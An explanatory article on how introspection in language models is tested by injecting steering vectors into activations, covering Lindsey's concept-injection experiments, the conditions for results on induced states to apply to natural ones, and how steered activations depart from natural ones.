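# Artificially induced internal states in introspection tests, and whether the results apply to natural states

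## Why introspection tests create artificial internal states

Researchers who study introspection in large language models want to know whether a model can report its internal states as it runs, such as which concept it is representing, how sure it is of an answer, or what it is about to write. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and it will produce such reports when asked. The reports are hard to check because the training text contains many descriptions of people's own thoughts, so a model can write a convincing self-description whether or not it corresponds to anything inside the model.

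Checking a model's report about itself, such as "I was thinking about the sea", requires knowing the model's internal state from some source other than the report. Researchers can measure a *natural state*, which is an internal state that arises when the unaltered model processes ordinary input. They can also create an *induced state* and then ask the model about it. So many introspection tests use induced states because the experimenter chose the state and therefore knows the correct answer. But a model might describe an induced state correctly and still be unreliable about its real beliefs, goals or reasoning.

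### Activations, and how to change them

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from these vectors, computes something and adds the result back to them. At any depth, the vector at a token position is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes as it runs, but here the word nearly always means the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token.

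Because the stream works by addition, an experimenter can add to it too. A *steering vector* is a direction in activation space that goes with some concept or trait. The usual way to get one is to run the model on text that involves the concept and on text that does not, and to subtract one average activation from the other. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) writes the intervention as

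h′ = h + α·v

where h is the activation the model would have had at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the injection strength. The later layers then work on h′ as if the earlier layers had produced it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a public demonstration in 2024 with "Golden Gate Claude", a model that talked about the Golden Gate Bridge incessantly because its makers had injected representations of the bridge into its activations.

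Fine-tuning is the slower way to induce a state. The experimenter trains the model further on chosen examples, which permanently changes its weights and can give it, for example, a preference for risky bets.

A *probe* is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to read a property such as positive sentiment from a model's activations. Because it does not change the activations, it can measure natural states, but only roughly. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) used probes for sentiment, moral acceptability and truth whose accuracy on test data averaged 73.1%. Even an accurate probe may pick up a property that plays no part in the model's behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what to conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

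Natural activations do not fill the space available to them. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that, on inputs the model handles stably, they lie on or near a low-dimensional set, the *manifold*. The manifold is like a two-dimensional sheet of paper hanging in a three-dimensional room, where almost every point is off the sheet. An activation is *off-manifold* when it lies outside the region that natural inputs produce. Nothing in the sum h + α·v keeps the result on the manifold, and the paper further assumes that a larger α means a larger deviation and less reliable processing downstream. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a random steering vector almost surely yields an activation that no prompt would produce. The theorem rules out only exact matches, so a steered activation could still be very close to a natural one. It does not establish how far off the manifold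 steering goes or whether that distance does any harm.

### The injected-thoughts experiment

The best-known test of this kind comes from Anthropic. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added steering vectors for known concepts to the residual streams of nine Claude models while asking the models about their internal states. He calls this technique *concept injection*.

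To get a vector for "dust", he gave the model the request "Tell me about dust." and recorded the activation at the very last token before the reply would begin. He recorded the same activation for 100 baseline words (gondolas, honey, justice and so on), took the mean and subtracted it:

v(dust) = a(dust) − mean of a over the baseline words

The subtraction removes what all requests of this form share and leaves what is specific to dust. At that token the model is about to write about dust, so the vector may represent a readiness to write about it as much as a thought of it. Lindsey made 50 such vectors, for words ranging from "bread" and "denim" to "sadness" and "algorithms".

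The model then received a different prompt, in which the user poses as an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's "mind". The user says that half the trials will contain an injected thought about a specific word and the other half will be controls. After a scripted "Ok" from the assistant, the user asks: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection begins at the blank line just before the trial starts and continues through every later token, including the model's answer. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spaced throughout each model, with 50 trials for each combination. He always injected the vector at the layer it came from.

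Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. To pass, a reply had to be coherent and claim an injected thought before naming the right concept or a close relative. The order matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept even if it has detected nothing. In one trial, the model being tested denied any injection, called its mental state "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. Such a reply fails under the grading rules because the model could have inferred the injection from its own earlier words. But the instructions to the grader are looser in other places. They accept a claim made "along with" the word, and they list "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the concept as an acceptable answer, which a model under ordinary steering pressure might well write without having detected anything.

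Claude Opus 4.1, which was Anthropic's most capable model when Lindsey ran the tests but has since been superseded, passed on about 20% of trials at its best setting. That setting used an injection about two thirds of the way through the network at a strength of 2, though a strength of 4 worked about as well. Without an injection, the production models never falsely claimed to detect one in 100 control trials. The 20% figure is uncertain because it represents about ten successes in 50 trials and is the best result from a sweep over many settings. The difference from the controls is better established, because a true false-alarm rate much above 3% would be unlikely to produce no false alarms in 100 trials. Later work has applied the method to open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama.

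Not every kind of model has a false-alarm rate of zero. Some "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic trains to avoid refusals, often claimed injections when there were none. The base models Lindsey tested, which have not been trained as assistants, also gave many false alarms, and none of them did better on injection trials than on controls. Post-training therefore contributes to the tendency to answer "no" by default, and without that tendency a "yes" carries little information.

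### Strength, bias and random directions

The result depends on the strength of the injected vector. The model typically denies that anything is there if the vector is too weak, and shows what Lindsey calls "brain damage" if it is too strong. Under a strong "dust" vector, it wrote of a faint speck of dust as though it could see one, and under a strong "vegetables" vector, it lost track of what it was. At the highest strengths, it often produced garbled text. *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account, places the successes in a "sweet spot" between too weak and too strong.

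A strength of 1 adds the same shift that the request about dust caused at its last token. The successes cluster at strengths of 2 and 4, which add two and four times that shift at every position from the blank line onwards. So the state that Opus 4.1 reported best was an exaggerated version of the natural state it came from.

Some failures were unrelated to size. After "ocean" was injected, one reply denied any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed, so the concept affected the output even though the model didn't report it.

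Lindsey reasonably regards the detection as the interesting part, because once a model has answered "yes", ordinary steering is enough to make it name the concept. The experiment therefore depends on whether the "yes" has a simpler explanation. The simplest is that injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" in general, or less confident in its usual "no". To test this, he injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, half of them factual (is Australia larger than Asia?) and half about the model (do you get tired?). The rate of "yes" did not rise. At high strengths the answers became neither yes nor no, but this did not happen at the strength of 2 that he had used in the main test. The control rules out a strong bias towards "yes", but it is less convincing against a mild one. The question about Australia has a clear answer, while the main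 prompt says that an injection is as likely as not, so a mild bias could change the answer about the injection without changing the answer about Australia.

The vector may also make the model more likely to talk about dust, and claiming to detect an injected thought may be the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey changed the last line of the prompt to invite the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention dust without claiming detection, but it still claimed detection in 18% of 50 trials.

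Lindsey injected random vectors to test whether any disturbance would prompt a report. The model reported nothing until these vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the size that worked for real concepts, and even then it reported something in only 9 of 100 trials, so a vector's direction evidently matters. But random vectors did sometimes work, and concept vectors with their sign reversed worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, although a reversed vector has no obvious meaning. In both cases the words the model offered ("mirror", "Pennsylvania", "awareness") followed no pattern, and Lindsey suspects that the model made them up. Researchers have disputed ever since whether models report the content of an injected state or just a disturbance.

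The results also depend on how much the model is told in advance. When Lindsey left out the explanation of injected thoughts and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept. Users who ask a deployed model about its reasoning don't explain injected thoughts to it first.

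### What a report must satisfy

Three of Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness are *accuracy*, *grounding* and *internality*. Accuracy requires the model's description of its internal state to be true. Grounding requires the description to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. Internality requires the state to influence the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A model fails this criterion if it concludes from its own strange replies that someone has jailbroken it (tricked it past its safety training).

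The last criterion, *metacognitive representation*, is the most demanding. Lindsey requires the model to represent the fact that it is in the state, and to base its report on that representation. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love". The sentence is true because of the stimulation, but nothing in the model represented the thought before the word appeared.

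Concept injection addresses the first two criteria directly, because the experimenter knows which concept he added and can vary it. The rule about order addresses the third. Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for the fourth. Asking whether there is an unexpected thought helps, because a model injected with "dust" cannot answer "yes" just by putting that concept into words. It needs some further step, but the experiment does not show what that step is.

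Internality is close to *privileged access*, an older notion from philosophy. Aoki and colleagues explain it using hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, whereas other people have to go by your face, your words or a measurement. A language model's report shows privileged access when it depends on internal information that nobody could recover from the input or output text. This is stricter than Lindsey's wording of internality because it rules out clues in the prompt as well as in the model's own replies.

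Definitions of introspection without this requirement are too broad. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. Its example was a model that inferred its own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its word choices are) from a sentence it had just written. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) objected that a person whose temperature is taken during sleep, and who reads the thermometer on waking, can report a fever accurately without introspecting. They then asked four GPT and Gemini models to write "factual" or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2 and to judge the setting. The models nearly always answered "high"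 after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text.

Song and colleagues would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. By that definition, a model can still be introspecting if a researcher matches its reliability with a probe that needs more computation, but not if a second chatbot can match it by reading the transcript. Lindsey finds this definition more compelling than the lightweight one. He also reserves the word "introspection" for access to internal states, which excludes results such as those in *Looking Inward* (2024), where fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than other models could predict it.

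By this standard, injection is an unusually clean test. The prompt is the same whether Lindsey injects the concept of dust, bread or nothing, so an outside reader can't guess the concept until the model's answer begins to reveal it. Natural states are usually easier to guess, because a model that is representing dust has usually just read something about dust, and anyone with the transcript could see that. Injection prevents such guesses by adding a state that the text didn't produce, but a model's states normally come from the text.

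Lindsey acknowledges that he cannot be certain his vectors have the same meaning for the model as for him. Models also did not encounter injection in training, so whatever produces the "yes" must have developed for some other purpose. He suggests a mechanism that detects activations that are unusual for their context, but has not identified one. Anthropic goes a little further, and takes a companion experiment, on whether a model accepts words that someone else has inserted into its response, as a sign that similar mechanisms operate in natural conditions. Lindsey himself cautions that injection places models in a setting unlike any they face in training or deployment, and that it is "unclear exactly how these results translate to more natural conditions".

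## What must hold for a result on an induced state to apply to a natural one

Lindsey's caution about natural conditions comes down to a difference between two probabilities. An injection test measures how often a model's report is right when the experimenter has created the state. Someone who wants to rely on the model's reports needs to know how often they are right when the same state arises by itself:

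p(induced) = P(R = s | do(S = s), q)

p(natural) = P(R = s | S = s, q)

S is the model's internal state, and s is one particular state, such as representing dust. R is the state the model reports, so R = s means the report is correct. The letter q stands for the question and any accompanying instructions, and the vertical bar means "given that". The notation do( ), from causal inference, marks a state that somebody set from outside, while plain S = s means the state arose naturally.

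p(natural) and p(induced) can differ even if the states are identical. A model may be able to infer a natural state from the text that produced it, so p(natural) could be higher than p(induced) even if the model can't introspect at all. p(natural) could also be lower if something about the induced state makes it easier to detect.

Even p(induced) contains an assumption. The experimenter doesn't set S to s directly. She adds a vector to an activation and hopes that the result is s, so what she measures is

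P(R = s | do(h → h + α·v), q)

and writing do(S = s) instead takes the meaning of the vector for granted. Some published rates also carry a further condition. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* leaves out garbled, off-topic and hallucinated replies before it calculates detection rates, and its filter admits settings at which as few as 5% of replies are coherent. An incoherent reply tells us little about introspection, so the exclusion is reasonable, but the resulting rate applies only to the replies that remain.

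Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured something close to both quantities in the same models. They had eight open-weight chat models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each hold 100 ten-turn conversations, and after every turn they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. Steering a model along the probe direction for a concept moved the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, which suggests that the ratings depend on the states. In the unsteered conversations, however, the ratings hardly followed the same probes. Their association with the model's state before the question was positive and statistically significant in only 13 of the 32 combinations, and in those the probe explained an average of 2% of the variation in the ratings.

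Part of the reason is that asking the question changed the state. At the start of the answer, probe scores were typically about three standard deviations away from those at the same place in the undisturbed conversation, and a question about the length of the last response moved them just as far. Steering showed that the rating depends on the state at the moment of answering, but a user would want to know the state before anyone asked. The models are small, and the probes could also be at fault, though they passed two separate checks. Still, a researcher who had seen only the steering result would have greatly overestimated what the ratings reveal.

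### Five conditions

The step from p(induced) to p(natural) is sound if five things are true:

1. The induced state has the same content for the model as the natural one.
2. The report comes about through the same computation in both cases.
3. The unnaturalness of the induced state is not itself the cue for the report.
4. The effect appears at strengths that occur naturally.
5. The two states are of the same kind.

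If one of these is false, the two probabilities may still happen to agree, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it.

It is hard to check whether an induced state and a natural one have the same content, because we have to infer what a vector represents. Lindsey's vector for "dust" may stand for a readiness to write about dust, and another of his experiments supports that reading. He gave the model a sentence, forced its answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. In that setting, the vector worked like an intention to say "bread". A correct report of such a vector may therefore show more about what the model is preparing to say than about what it represents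 when it reads a recipe.

The state must also cause the report. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that an intervention might cause both a state and an accurate report of it without the state causing the report, which they call *causal bypassing*. They first thought that the yes-or-no part of Lindsey's experiment avoided this problem, because a vector for text in capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of being injected. Derek Shiller then objected in a comment that a steered model might say "yes" just to lead up to the concept, as a playwright who has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" into a scene about brain stimulation might have the patient say yes, he sees one.

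In response to this objection, Lindsey tried a variant prompt that let the model talk about any concept it liked after saying "no", and detection hardly fell. Another comment in the same discussion proposed a harder test, in which the experimenter tells the model that any injected thoughts will be about one concept but injects a different one. If the "yes" were only a way of bringing up the injected concept, the model should now tend to answer "no".

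Even a report that does depend on the induced state may depend on it through a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive and the intervention switches on. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a tiny network with three hidden units, which labels an input "A" if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Two natural A inputs score 0.25 and 0.5, using the first and second units, while two natural B inputs score 0. The third unit is inactive for all four. The researchers made a simple steering vector by subtracting the average B activation from the average A activation, then added it to both B inputs without rescaling it. The network now labeled both as A, with scores of 0.5 and 0.25. The 0.5 came entirely from the third unit, while the 0.25 came from the first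 unit, as it does for a real A. The same vector therefore gave the expected label both times but used the natural route only once, and no one could have told the difference from the labels alone.

Grant and colleagues stress that a departure from natural activations can invalidate one conclusion without affecting another. The third unit doesn't affect the claim that the vector changes the label, but it means the experiment fails to show that the network recognises natural A inputs in this way.

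An induced state could prompt a report because it is unnatural. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, imagine a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes some threshold. This rule could detect injections reliably but would never report a natural state of ordinary size, so its p(natural) would be zero. To separate size from intervention, they suggest testing large unaltered activations and alterations that leave the size normal.

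*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) controlled for the length of the injected vector in a different way. Three open-weight models had to say which of ten tokens had received an injection. They did better than chance (10%) when the injection was a concept vector, but worse than chance when it was a random vector of the same length, so length alone cannot explain their success. They could be responding to a subtler cue, such as a concept that doesn't belong in its context, which is the explanation Lindsey suspects. A mechanism that responds to misplaced concepts would not respond to a representation of dust that arises in the middle of a paragraph about dust.

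Strength matters because p(induced) varies with α, the injection strength. Lindsey's best results came at two and four times the shift that a request about the word produces. For Llama 3.1 405B, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* kept only strengths of 7 to 10, after requiring some coherence and a peak detection rate of at least 25%. Since coherence falls as strength rises, the weaker injections were presumably excluded because the model detected too few of them. The two scales are not comparable, because the vectors differ in length, but neither headline rate describes a state at its ordinary strength.

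Natural states also vary in strength from one token to the next. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model copied out a sentence while following an instruction to "think about" something unrelated, such as aquariums. The concept appeared in the activations without being injected, rising sharply on some tokens and fading on others in no obvious pattern. An injection adds the same vector at every position, so a mechanism that needs a sustained signal might detect an injected concept and miss a natural one.

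The result must also extend to the kind of state in question. Most of the evidence concerns single words, and even among these the success rate varies. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". A belief has more structure than a word. To believe that bread is fattening, a model must represent a claim and somehow treat it as true. A goal or a line of reasoning would have to influence what the model does over many tokens. Lindsey lists propositions, behavioural propensities and preferences as things still to test.

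There is little reason to assume that a model that can report one kind of state can also report another. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of a model trained to count the places where somebody has copied the residual stream from one token to the next. The model would probably become good at this, but that wouldn't obviously make it better at reporting its preferences. Lindsey similarly concludes that Opus 4.1 uses different mechanisms for two introspective tasks. The injection that made it accept "bread" as its own word worked best slightly over halfway through the network, while it detected injected thoughts best when they were injected about two thirds of the way through.

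### An illustration with odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a test can tell us about the cue. The numbers here are invented. A model says that it detects an injected thought on 60 of 100 injection trials and on none of 100 controls. One explanation is that it reads its state, in the sense that it can tell when something has altered its activations. The other is that it notices something odd, whatever the source. The rule for updating is

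new odds = old odds × P(data | reads its state) ÷ P(data | notices something odd)

The model's state is unusual on every injection trial and on none of the controls, so both explanations predict a "yes" on 60% of the injection trials and none of the controls. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the experiment leaves the odds between the two explanations unchanged. More trials don't help, because 600 out of 1,000 would also give a ratio of 1. Singh and colleagues make this point about Lindsey's design, in which the model's state is unusual only on the trials where he altered the activations.

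Now add a condition in which only the prompt is odd. The user tells the model that it is obsessed with dust and must relate everything to it, and nobody touches the activations. If the model notices oddness of any kind, it should claim an injection about as often as before, say 60% of the time. If it can tell when its activations have been altered, it should rarely do so, say 5% of the time. Each "yes" then multiplies the odds in favour of state-reading by 0.05 ÷ 0.60, or 1/12. Each "no" multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4. Starting from even odds, ten such trials would give the following:

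| "Yes" answers in 10 odd-prompt trials | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 5,700 to 1 for reading its state |
| 2 | about 7 to 1 for reading its state |
| 3 | about 4 to 1 for noticing something odd |
| 6 | about 94,000 to 1 for noticing something odd |

Ten trials of the new kind can help distinguish a model that reads its state from one that only notices oddness, which no number of trials of the old kind could do. The odds between these two explanations also affect the estimate of p(natural). If the other four conditions hold, a model that reads its state should report a natural one about 60% of the time, and a model that only notices oddness should almost never report a natural state that fits its context. The expected rate is therefore about 30% at even odds and about 53% at odds of 7 to 1 for state-reading.

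The extreme figures in the table deserve little weight, because they assume that the trials are independent and that only two explanations are possible. A third is that injection might push the model towards answering "yes" to any question. This would also produce 60 out of 100 on injection trials and none on controls. It would produce "no" on the odd-prompt trials, as state-reading would, because nothing is injected there. Distinguishing this bias from state-reading requires a different control, such as Lindsey's unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", which Opus 4.1 passed. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the shift towards "yes" on the introspection question with the shift on a factual one, across 40 combinations of layer and strength, and concluded that a general bias towards "yes" confounds the test in small open-source models.

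The 5% figure is open to question too. Singh and colleagues grant that a model could monitor the content of its states without identifying their source. Such a model might detect a strong representation of dust, fail to trace it to the prompt, and report an injection. The experiment would then count that report as evidence against state-reading, even though the model had read its state. When Singh and colleagues ran a prompt-only condition on open-weight models, the models often reported odd prompts as injections.

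### Existence and reliability

Induced states are still needed. Because natural states vary with the text that produces them, the only way to show that a report depends on the state is to change the state and leave the text alone. Psychologists have never been able to do this with people. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that an experimenter cannot set a specific internal representation in a human participant and then ask about it, and has to work through the stimulus instead. This dependence also has practical value. Morris and Plunkett argue that a report that depends on the current state is more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations than one that draws on stored self-knowledge, such as "I am risk-seeking".

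One success can be enough to establish a capacity. If a model never claims an injection on control trials and names the right concept on even a few injection trials, something in the network must carry information from the altered activations to the report, and nobody trained it to do so. Lindsey injected a concept while models read an unrelated sentence, and found that they could both name the concept and copy the sentence. Removing the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt seemed to make the Opus models much worse at this, so he calls the result an "existence proof" of the capability "rather than a statement about its generality".

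But existence and reliability are different claims, and the evidence for one is weak evidence for the other:

existence: p(induced) exceeds the false-alarm rate for at least one choice of s, α, layer and q

reliability: p(natural) is high on average over the states that occur in use, weighted by how often they occur

To show that a model can detect an induced state at all, a researcher may search for the layer, strength and wording that work best, because one successful setting is enough. But since that setting was chosen for its success, the result is a poor guide to how often the model detects such states on average.

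Strictly speaking, the success also shows only that the model can report induced states. The third unit in Grant and colleagues' toy network did nothing until someone added a vector. Likewise, a model's weights could contain a route from activations to reports even if no natural state ever triggers it. Training seems unlikely to produce an elaborate mechanism with no use, so the route probably does something on natural inputs, but its function there may not be to report the model's own states.

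Rare states pose a further problem, even if p(natural) is as high as p(induced). Suppose both are the invented 60% again, and the state, perhaps a hidden goal, is present in one conversation in 100. Finding no false alarms in 100 controls is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce 60 correct reports and 297 false ones, so only about one report in six would be true. The injection test would not reveal this, because half of its trials are injections.

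A negative result is no safer to apply to natural states than a positive one. If any of the five conditions fails, the test can produce a false negative as easily as a false positive, so a model that cannot report an induced state may still be able to report a natural one. The vector may not represent in the model what the experimenter intends, or it may disrupt the computation that would have produced the report. A natural state may also come with other activity that the reporting mechanism needs and a single vector lacks.

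*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that language models do not report injected pain states. In its main prompts, the model reads a task message, then says whether anything changed while it was reading, chooses among five descriptions, and rates the intensity from 0 to 10. A model could fail to report the injected state because it did not register the injected pattern, because it could not recover an earlier state, or because the pattern is unlike anything that arises in it naturally. The null result is evidence about reports of that injection, but it can't show that the model would fail to report natural distress, if it has any.

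A model may also fail to report an injection because of how researchers ask. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the injection affected only an earlier part of the conversation and ended before the question. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might gain access to such earlier states, the model identified 39.9% of injections, with false alarms on 0.8% of controls. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) concludes that models have more introspective ability than ordinary prompting brings out. A model can also represent the detection internally while its sampled answer denies it, according to earlier work cited in *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026).

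## How steered activations depart from natural ones, and when it matters

A steered model may produce its report by a different computation from an unsteered one, depending partly on where the steering puts its activations. Even if no prompt would produce a steered activation exactly, it may be close to a natural one, or it may be far from all of them. The difference may or may not affect later layers. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from interpretability research, where experimenters change an activation to find out what the network uses it for.

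### Natural parts in an unnatural combination

An intervention can leave the natural region even if everything it inserts is natural. Suppose activations have only two coordinates and the natural ones fill a disc of radius r, with its centre at (0, 0). Two of them, on the edge of the disc, are (r, 0) and (0, r). To find out what the first coordinate does, an experimenter copies its value from the first activation into the second. Researchers call this *activation patching*. The result is (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

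√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

which puts it outside the disc. Grant and colleagues use this example to prove that patching must eventually produce an off-manifold activation if the experimenter tries enough pairs. Their general version covers any number of dimensions. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes keeps every patched activation inside. A ball or a tilted box does not, and neither does any region in which the value of one coordinate limits the possible values of another.

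Concept injection adds a vector instead of copying a coordinate, but it can also move an activation outside the disc. If the activation for "dust" is (r, 0) and the average over the baseline words is at the centre of the disc, the steering vector is (r, 0). Adding it once to a natural activation at (0, r) gives (r, r) again. At a strength of 4, the result is (4r, r), about 4.1r from the centre.

Nobody knows the true shape of the natural region in a large model, so researchers have to measure how far real interventions move activations outside it. Grant and colleagues measured three kinds of intervention. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average activations, much as concept injection does. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of features and rebuilds it from them, with some error. Distributed alignment search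 (DAS) learns a rotation of activation space that gives one variable its own subspace, then copies that subspace's contents from one input to another.

Each altered activation had a natural counterpart that it should have matched. The researchers compared the two sets using *earth mover's distance*, the average distance that the activations in one set would have to move to form the other. With all three methods, even the autoencoder, which only has to copy its input, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other in a baseline comparison. Grant and colleagues note that this departure does not make the methods invalid. They also cite experiments that altered activations much more, multiplying feature values by as much as 15.

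### Straight lines through curved regions

Steering moves an activation in a straight line. If the natural activations lie along a curve, a straight line between two of them crosses a region that none of them occupies. On a circle of radius r, the midpoint of the line between two points separated by an angle θ falls short of the circle by

r(1 − cos(θ/2))

Activations for the days of the week form a loop, so a long straight step from one day towards another strays further from natural activations than a short one. If the seven days sat evenly around a perfect circle, the midpoint between neighbouring days would be close to the circle, inside it by about 10% of the radius. The midpoint between Tuesday and Friday would be inside it by about 78%, near the centre, where no day's activations lie.

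*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of steering a model between natural activations. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged its activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points on the way from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation", and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day near the midpoint.

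To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the output probabilities the model produces without intervention, then added up how far the outputs deviated from that curve along each path. A lower total means more natural behaviour.

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

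The straight line was about 2.8 times worse on average. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural way, without using the activation curve. The path they found resembled the curve more closely than a straight line did. The fit was good for weekdays (an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line) and weaker for ages (0.47 against 0.24). This makes it less likely that the curve is just a product of how they fitted it.

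Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a state closer to the kind that a self-report might describe. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one had roughly the same mean and spread as the distribution, so its output showed its implicit belief about the distribution. When the mean varied and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations lay along a curve.

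The researchers then tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and for 300. As the mean approached 500, the spread also grew well beyond 100. When they moved the activation along the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to 100.

So a vector that should have changed only what the model expected also changed how sure it was. Suppose a researcher had used this vector to test self-reports, and the model had said it was now less certain of the next number. The report would have been right, but the researcher would have marked it irrelevant or wrong if the answer key mentioned only the mean.

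A wide spread can also occur naturally. When Sarfati and colleagues changed the source's mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list, without steering, the model's predicted mean soon caught up. Its predicted spread first widened and took roughly 300 tokens to settle. A useful test would be to compare the steered activations with those from this transition. If they are similar, steering along the straight line produced a natural state, though not the one the experimenter wanted.

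These results all concern numbers or things with a natural order, and even there the manifold is an approximation. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) use the same four tasks but decline to claim that a smooth manifold exists, since their data consist of a few hundred facts with about 21 paraphrases each. Their method, which learns the geometry without a label for each prompt, gave more natural behaviour than the earlier methods for weekdays and months but not for letters and ages. Unlike "Tuesday", the word "dust" has no obvious neighbours, so nobody can say yet how much curvature matters for concept injection. Steering strength may matter more. Wurgaft and colleagues never went beyond the natural activation at the end of the path, whereas Lindsey's most successful injections exaggerated the natural shift.

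Neuroscientists met this problem earlier with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen brain cells on or off. In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) considered what such perturbations can reveal about causes, given that some stay on the manifold of natural activity and others leave it. Staying on it is difficult in practice, and *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes stimulation in naturally occurring patterns as an emerging challenge. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* suggests a further distinction between "on-dynamics" and "off-dynamics" perturbations. Natural activity moves along the manifold in particular directions, so an ordinary pattern can still come at the wrong moment. Concept injection could fail in this way too, because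 it uses a constant vector.

### Why a distance check can miss the change

A researcher might hope to detect a harmful departure by checking how unusual the steered activation is. An example with invented numbers shows why this can fail. An activation in 4,096 dimensions has a length of 100. The experimenter adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, along a principal axis (one of the independent directions of natural variation) on which natural activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The new length is

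√(100² + 4²) ≈ 100.08

and the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is 0.999. By either measure almost nothing has happened. Along the axis itself, though, the activation has moved by 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 standard deviations. If the natural values follow a normal distribution, a value that extreme turns up about once in 10¹⁵ draws.

*Mahalanobis distance* looks like the right remedy because it takes the natural spread into account. It divides the deviation on each axis by the standard deviation on that axis, squares the results and adds them up:

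d² = Σ (xᵢ ÷ σᵢ)²

For normally distributed activations in 4,096 dimensions, d² has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. The steering adds 8² = 64, only about 0.7 of that standard deviation, so ordinary variation in the other 4,095 dimensions hides the change. If the detection threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, an activation that starts at the average d² would have to shift by more than 13 standard deviations along a single axis to cross it.

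A later layer may still respond to this difference. Suppose one of its units outputs max(0, x − 3), where x is the position along that axis. A natural activation would have to be more than 6 standard deviations from the mean to activate this unit, so in practice the unit outputs 0 for natural activations. The steered activation has x = 4, so the unit outputs 1. If the experimenter instead adds a vector of length 40 in a direction that no later layer uses, the Mahalanobis distance might be very large, but the rest of the network would compute exactly what it computed before.

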